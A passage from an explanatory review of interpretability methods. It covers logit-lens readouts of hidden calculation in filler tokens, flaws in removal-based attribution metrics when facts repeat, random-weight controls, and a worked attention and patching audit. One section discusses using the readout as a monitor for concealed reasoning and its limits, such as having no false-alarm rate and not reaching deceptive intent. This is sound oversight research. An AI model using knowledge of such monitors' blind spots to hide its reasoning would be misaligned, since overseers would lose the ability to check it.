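Without the words, the judge did about as well as taking the top two numbers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects from candidates in the list rather than generating its own. The last row only partly supports this. When the correct numbers were removed, the judge still named both in 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's cases, so it must have worked them out, most likely from the names of elements. Those names came from the model's internal states, but the 82.3% reflects both the lens and the judge's knowledge of chemistry. The judge added almost nothing on the equations, which offer no such clues.

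The readout seems robust. Most of the experiments used compressed 4-bit versions of the models. Repeating the two-fact analysis of DeepSeek V3 at higher precision raised Sonnet's result from 82.4% to 86.6%. With a Jacobian lens, which also accounts for how later layers transform a state, all three values appeared at the same layers and positions, and accuracies differed by no more than two points.

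### Limits of the pipeline

All four tasks have an intermediate value that can be expressed as a number or name. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token, and the logit lens can show only what lines up with the vocabulary. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks that decompose this cleanly, in models that don't conceal information.

The judge also had more help than a real auditor might have. In the standard prompt for two-fact addition, it was told that the model had been doing a calculation and asked which two numbers the model was thinking about. Every test involved a real hidden value, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. The pipeline always produces 50 tokens, and a judge asked for two numbers may pick two from them even when the filler dots hold no hidden values. Before using the pipeline as a monitor, a developer should test it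 on filler from prompts that require no calculation.

The evidence covers two models in depth and Kimi K2.5 on one decoding task. Kimi K2's decoding results cover only two of the four task families. The pipeline needs full internal states, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as Claude, Gemini or GPT. They can only measure whether filler improves those models' answers.

Hidden intermediate results also occur outside filler tokens. *MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the correct answer was the top word in the residual stream for 89% to 92% of questions that required recalling a fact, and for 39% to 63% of those that required several steps. For ordering puzzles, the answer emerged only as the model wrote its final steps.

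Theory also suggests that some reasoning must be written out. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A simplified type of transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to the string's length, but the number of dots it needs grows faster than any polynomial. Real transformers use a different kind of attention, so we can't infer from the theorem how much a deployed model can calculate over dots.

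## How to check an explanation before relying on it

Suppose passages A and B both state the answer to a question, and an attribution method correctly ranks A first. When an evaluator removes A, the model still answers from B, so the top-1 drop is zero, the same as for an irrelevant passage. The unchanged answer shows only that the model can answer without A. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that evaluators can take an unchanged prediction as a sign that an explanation is unfaithful, but this inference is wrong when the text repeats the evidence.

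Removing more passages helps only if the method ranks every copy near the top. The linear datamodeling score has a similar weakness when there are many copies. Its random removals rarely take out all of them, so it mostly measures how well the method predicts small fluctuations in the output.

These metrics also favour methods that remove parts of the input in the same way the metrics do. Trinh and colleagues point out that top-1 drop closely matches leave-one-out, and that the linear datamodeling score matches ContextCite, which fits its weights to random removals. With Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores were 0.77 to 0.90 across three datasets, while TracLLM's were 0.67 to 0.73.

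As an alternative, they measured the model's accuracy with no passages, all passages, only the top $k$, and all except the top $k$:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{top}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rest}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}} .$$

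On Trinh and colleagues' cybersecurity questions, the order of the two methods reversed. With Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top passage had a utility of 0.86, compared with 0.57 for ContextCite's. The datasets differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows how much the choice of test matters. Trinh and colleagues then combine utility and removal impact by taking the square root of their product. This again penalizes a method that picks a perfect copy, which gets a combined score of 0 because its removal impact is 0, even though its utility is 1. It is better to report the two numbers separately.

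### How the removal rule changes the verdict

Removal also produces text unlike the model's usual input. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much this matters with seven language models and four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced it with words from other examples. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size, and counted how often the explanation's tokens preserved more of the prediction than the random sets did.

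On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanation from Llama-3.2's attention scores beat random tokens 86% of the time when tokens were deleted, but only 43% when they were replaced. On long film reviews, it beat random tokens 71% of the time with deletion and 92% with replacement. Both methods introduce bias, since deletion leaves broken text and replacement can add competing evidence.

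In 18 of 56 tests with deletion, the tokens the explanation picked did worse than random tokens, though in most of these only slightly, with win rates between 40% and 50%. Without the random sets, nobody would have noticed this, because deleting almost any text lowers the probability of the output.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in image models, where the ranking of over 15 attribution methods depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also prove that it arises in linear models. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (1, 5), setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 5, so gradient times input scores better when the test uses zeros. Adding noise to $x_1$ changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to $x_2$, so the plain gradient scores better when the test uses noise.

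Some metrics use each word's score as the probability of keeping it, instead of always keeping or deleting it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this can reward a method just for giving high scores. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives the squares of those numbers. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 3.0 words on average and the second 2.3. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to whatever power makes the expected number of kept words the same for every method.

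They also run each test twice, once letting the model recompute its attention and once with the original attention frozen. Comparing the two results could help when evidence is repeated. Suppose a head puts 0.45 of its attention on each of two copies and 0.10 elsewhere. If they blank one copy and let the model recompute its attention, the other copy's weight can rise to 0.82, and the output may hardly change. With frozen attention, the head loses half of the information it was copying about the answer.

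### Repeated facts in long documents

*One Fact, Many Places*, a study from October 2026, measured how often real documents contain such copies. Of 154 questions about long PDFs, 19.5% had at least one other region that stated a required fact as fully as the annotated source. The share was about half for financial reports. Claude did the annotation, and two people who rechecked a sample found it had missed some copies. Correcting for these misses raises the overall estimate to 30% to 33%, but that correction rests on a small sample.

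The researchers then selected 157 facts, 59 with copies and 98 without, to test the effect of hiding the source. The main test gave four models six-page excerpts that always included a copy if the fact had one. The researchers left three facts with copies only on the same page for a separate test. Each run either left the excerpt uncovered or used grey boxes to cover the annotated source, only the copies, every instance of the fact, or random lines with the same total area. The text-only model received a "masked" label in place of the hidden lines.

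The table covers only answers that were correct with nothing hidden, and gives the share that stayed correct.

| Model | Fact with copies, source hidden | Fact with copies, every instance hidden | Fact without copies, source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

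For facts with copies, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the source was hidden but not when every instance was hidden. A test that hides only one region would make the source look unnecessary in all of these cases, even though the answer depended on the fact. Hiding random boxes changed only 4% to 10% of answers.

The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model for facts with copies. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 also failed a validity check set in advance, because too many answers survived masking even when the fact supposedly had no copy. In most of those cases, the excerpt did still contain the fact, for example in a picture. Such missed copies let answers survive both masks, which makes the measured effect smaller.

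Hiding one region tests whether the model can answer without it, and hiding every instance of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test can show which copy of the fact the model used.

ContextCite had trouble with the same documents. With 128 random removals on the text-only model, the source's average score was 32.8 for facts without copies and 10.1 for facts with them. All the copies together scored 30.6, so the method had found the fact but divided the score among the copies. The source's average rank worsened from 2.7 to 13.0, so an analyst who reads only the top five passages would miss it.

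Benchmarks can have the same problem. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, 2026) describes 296,000 question-answer pairs, each labelled with the part of the document that supports the answer. The labelling procedure hides each element of a page in turn and picks the one whose absence makes the answer least predictable. A filter then drops ambiguous cases, including some where the page repeats the information.

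The repeated-facts researchers compared this benchmark with their own annotations and found that it kept 68% of the questions without a copy (78 of 115) but only 37% of those with one (11 of 30). They didn't have the filter's logs, so they couldn't confirm that the copies caused questions to be dropped, but the gap appeared for every type of evidence. Removal-based methods will probably look more reliable on such a benchmark than on the documents it came from.

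### Planting evidence and removing every copy

A good test needs a correct answer that doesn't come from a removal experiment. An evaluator can create one by inventing a fact and planting it in known places. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on fictitious knowledge, then tested whether attribution methods could find the training documents it came from. Redundancy and distractors consistently made the methods worse. The evidence was concentrated in a small part of each document, and using only the highest token scores instead of the average raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

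The same approach works for passages in a prompt. The evaluator first checks that the model can answer with the planted fact but not without it. They then plant it once, twice and ten times, add a distractor, and make another version where the answer requires two passages together. Leave-one-out should miss only the duplicates, and testing each passage alone should miss only the joint evidence. If either method gives a different result, the code may have a bug, or the model may not be using the evidence as intended.

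Removing all copies of a fact together requires finding them first. In the repeated-facts study, a vision-language model wrote down the fact the source supplied. A search collected passages with the same key words or similar content, and the model checked whether each one stated the fact by itself. Hiding the source and the accepted passages lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% in the three models with a full comparison. That closed 78% of the gap to hiding every annotated instance.

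However, the search found only 55% of the pages with copies, so an answer may survive because the search missed a copy. Hiding every passage that contained a key word removed more of the answers, but it covered three times the area. It also changed 9.5% of the answers about facts without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checked set.

Random removals of the same size help to separate the loss of evidence from the loss of text. If $r$ of $M$ random sets lower the output at least as much as the suspected copies do, Basu and Chakraborty's test gives

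$$p = \frac{1+r}{M+1} .$$

With 50 random sets, the smallest possible value is about 0.02.

### Rewording the text and comparing methods

Sengupta and colleagues warn that rewording an instruction or reordering passages can shift attribution scores without changing the output. To test for this, we can reword the passages several times, keep only the versions that leave the answer and its probability about the same, and compare their attribution scores.

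Comparing scores before and after rewording requires a baseline, because many methods' scores vary even on identical text. In the repeated-facts study, ContextCite's scores from 64 removals had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with its scores from 128 removals on the same input. A correlation of 0.5 after rewording would therefore not show whether the rewording affected the scores.

Stable scores can still be wrong. For example, a method that always ranks the BOS token first gives stable scores regardless of which tokens the model used. If changing the order of two copies changes the scores, they may still be right, because the model may have switched from using one copy to using the other.

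Agreement between two methods is useful only if they fail in different ways. Leave-one-out and plain gradients both miss duplicates, so low scores from both are weak evidence that a passage is irrelevant. Leave-one-out and testing each passage alone make a better pair. If both give a passage a high score, the model needed it and could have answered from it alone. If only the second score is high, the text probably contains a copy of the passage.

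Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing an explanation with both deletion and replacement, and treating the difference between the results as a measure of uncertainty. For one Qwen model, the two methods gave win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%. This close agreement suggests that unusual text created by the edits had little effect on the result, but both methods leave any unnoticed copy of the evidence in place.

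### Testing the method where there is nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

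The paper includes a similar demonstration with BERT. A version of the network with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe trained on its activations still predicted sentiment better than chance. This can happen because a random network gives each word its own vector, and the probe can learn which vectors go with negative reviews. A fair test of a probe therefore compares its accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on a random one, not just with 50%.

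The same control works for heat maps. If a map looks just as convincing when the model has random weights, its pattern comes from the text or the method. Less demanding versions include shuffling the labels or randomizing only one block of the network.

We can also test the attribution method on a simple program whose rules we know. For example, if the program labels a review negative when it contains certain words, we can check whether the method attributes the label to those words.

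In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) stress-tested two popular methods in this way and concluded that both fail. Their tests are worth copying, but the design of the tests doesn't support all of their claims.

In the first half, they shuffled token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores. They report that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured, and that by the middle layers a token's state no longer closely resembled its original embedding. They give no figures for either result and don't say how many inputs they used or who judged the maps. Later layers add other information to a token's state, so it can move away from its embedding and still identify the word.

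Researchers trained a small model to take BERT's embedding of a word and predict the properties people associate with that word. They repeated this with shuffled properties and with random noise. To find the highest score the procedure could reach, they also predicted each table of properties from itself.

| Dataset | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible when shuffled | Noise |
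|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The shuffled properties reached only 33% to 41% of the real properties' scores in Abdelhalim and colleagues' table, although the researchers write that they reached "nearly the same scores." The shuffled properties had lower ceilings, but they also reached only 51% to 77% of those ceilings, while the real properties reached 82% to 93% of theirs.

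Another test gave words the wrong category, which lowered the McRae score from 0.25 to 0.23. We'd expect a small drop, since all the other properties stayed correct.

The control still shows that a score of 0.10 on McRae would be no evidence that the embeddings contain those properties, since shuffled embeddings score just as well. An evaluator of token attribution can report the same three numbers: the real explanation's score, its score after shuffling across tokens, and the best score any explanation could get.

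### A complete audit

The following example uses invented text and illustrative figures to show how the checks work together. A model receives four passages and the question "On which day is there no winter ferry?"

- **A:** The ferry does not run on Tuesday in winter.
- **B:** From November to March the boat stays in port on Tuesday.
- **C:** The island café closes on Monday.
- **D:** A return ticket costs 12 euros.

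The model answers "Tuesday" with a probability of 0.96. Without any passages the probability is 0.14, about the same as guessing one of the seven days at random, so the model isn't answering from memory.

The analyst first measures attention from the position that produces the answer, across all layers and heads, and then corrects it for vector length. The middle column gives the average vector length, weighted by attention.

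| Tokens | Share of attention | Average vector length | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 62% | 0.04 | 7% |
| Full stop of A | 9% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Full stop of B | 7% | 1.0 | 19% |
| Words of A | 5% | 0.9 | 12% |
| Words of B | 4% | 0.9 | 10% |
| Passage C | 5% | 0.7 | 9% |
| Passage D | 2% | 0.6 | 3% |
| Question and template | 6% | 0.8 | 13% |

BOS is a sink, so the analyst leaves it out of the explanation. The full stops of A and B still account for 46% of the corrected total, about twice as much as the words before them. In a copy of the model with random weights, they account for 3%, so their high share comes from what the model learned.

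To test whether the activation at A's full stop stores the day, the analyst writes a second prompt in which A says "Friday". They then copy activations from the second run into the first, one at a time, at a middle layer they chose beforehand using other prompts. They run the test once with B in both prompts and once with B in neither. Each cell gives the probabilities of "Tuesday" and "Friday".

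| Activation copied | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.01 |
| Full stop of A | 0.91, 0.05 | 0.41, 0.52 |
| "winter" in A | 0.95, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.05 |
| "ferry" in A | 0.96, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.01 |

With B present, the swap seems to do little, because the model can still get "Tuesday" from B. Without B, the same swap makes "Friday" the more likely answer. The effect is much larger at the full stop than at "winter", which also comes after the changed word. Swapping "ferry", which comes before the change, has no effect, as expected.

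Next, the analyst removes single passages and pairs.

| Removed | Probability of "Tuesday" |
|---|---|
| A | 0.95 |
| B | 0.94 |
| C | 0.97 |
| D | 0.96 |
| A and B | 0.17 |
| C and D | 0.97 |
| Any other pair | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Removing any one sentence has little effect. The top-1 drop for A is 0.01, but removing A and B together gives a drop of 1.73. The interaction is 0.96 − 0.95 − 0.94 + 0.17 = −0.76, a clear sign of redundancy. A alone gives a probability of 0.93 and B alone gives 0.91, so either is enough. Replacing both with unrelated sentences of similar length gives 0.19, so broken text probably didn't cause the drop.

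Finally, the analyst rewords and reorders the passages ten times. The answer stays the same each time, and removing both A and B always lowers its probability below 0.25. But A has a higher corrected attention score than B in only six of the ten versions, so the analyst doesn't report that A mattered more.

The tests don't support saying that the model got its answer from A, that A and B each contributed half, or that a full stop caused the answer. The analyst can write:

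> The answer "Tuesday" depended on a fact that passages A and B both state, and either passage was enough. Removing both lowered the probability of the answer from 0.96 to 0.17, while removing just one made almost no difference. When B was absent, the full stop at the end of A held information about the day that affected the answer. These tests do not show which passage the model used when both were present. They cover one model and one question, with ten rewordings of the passages.
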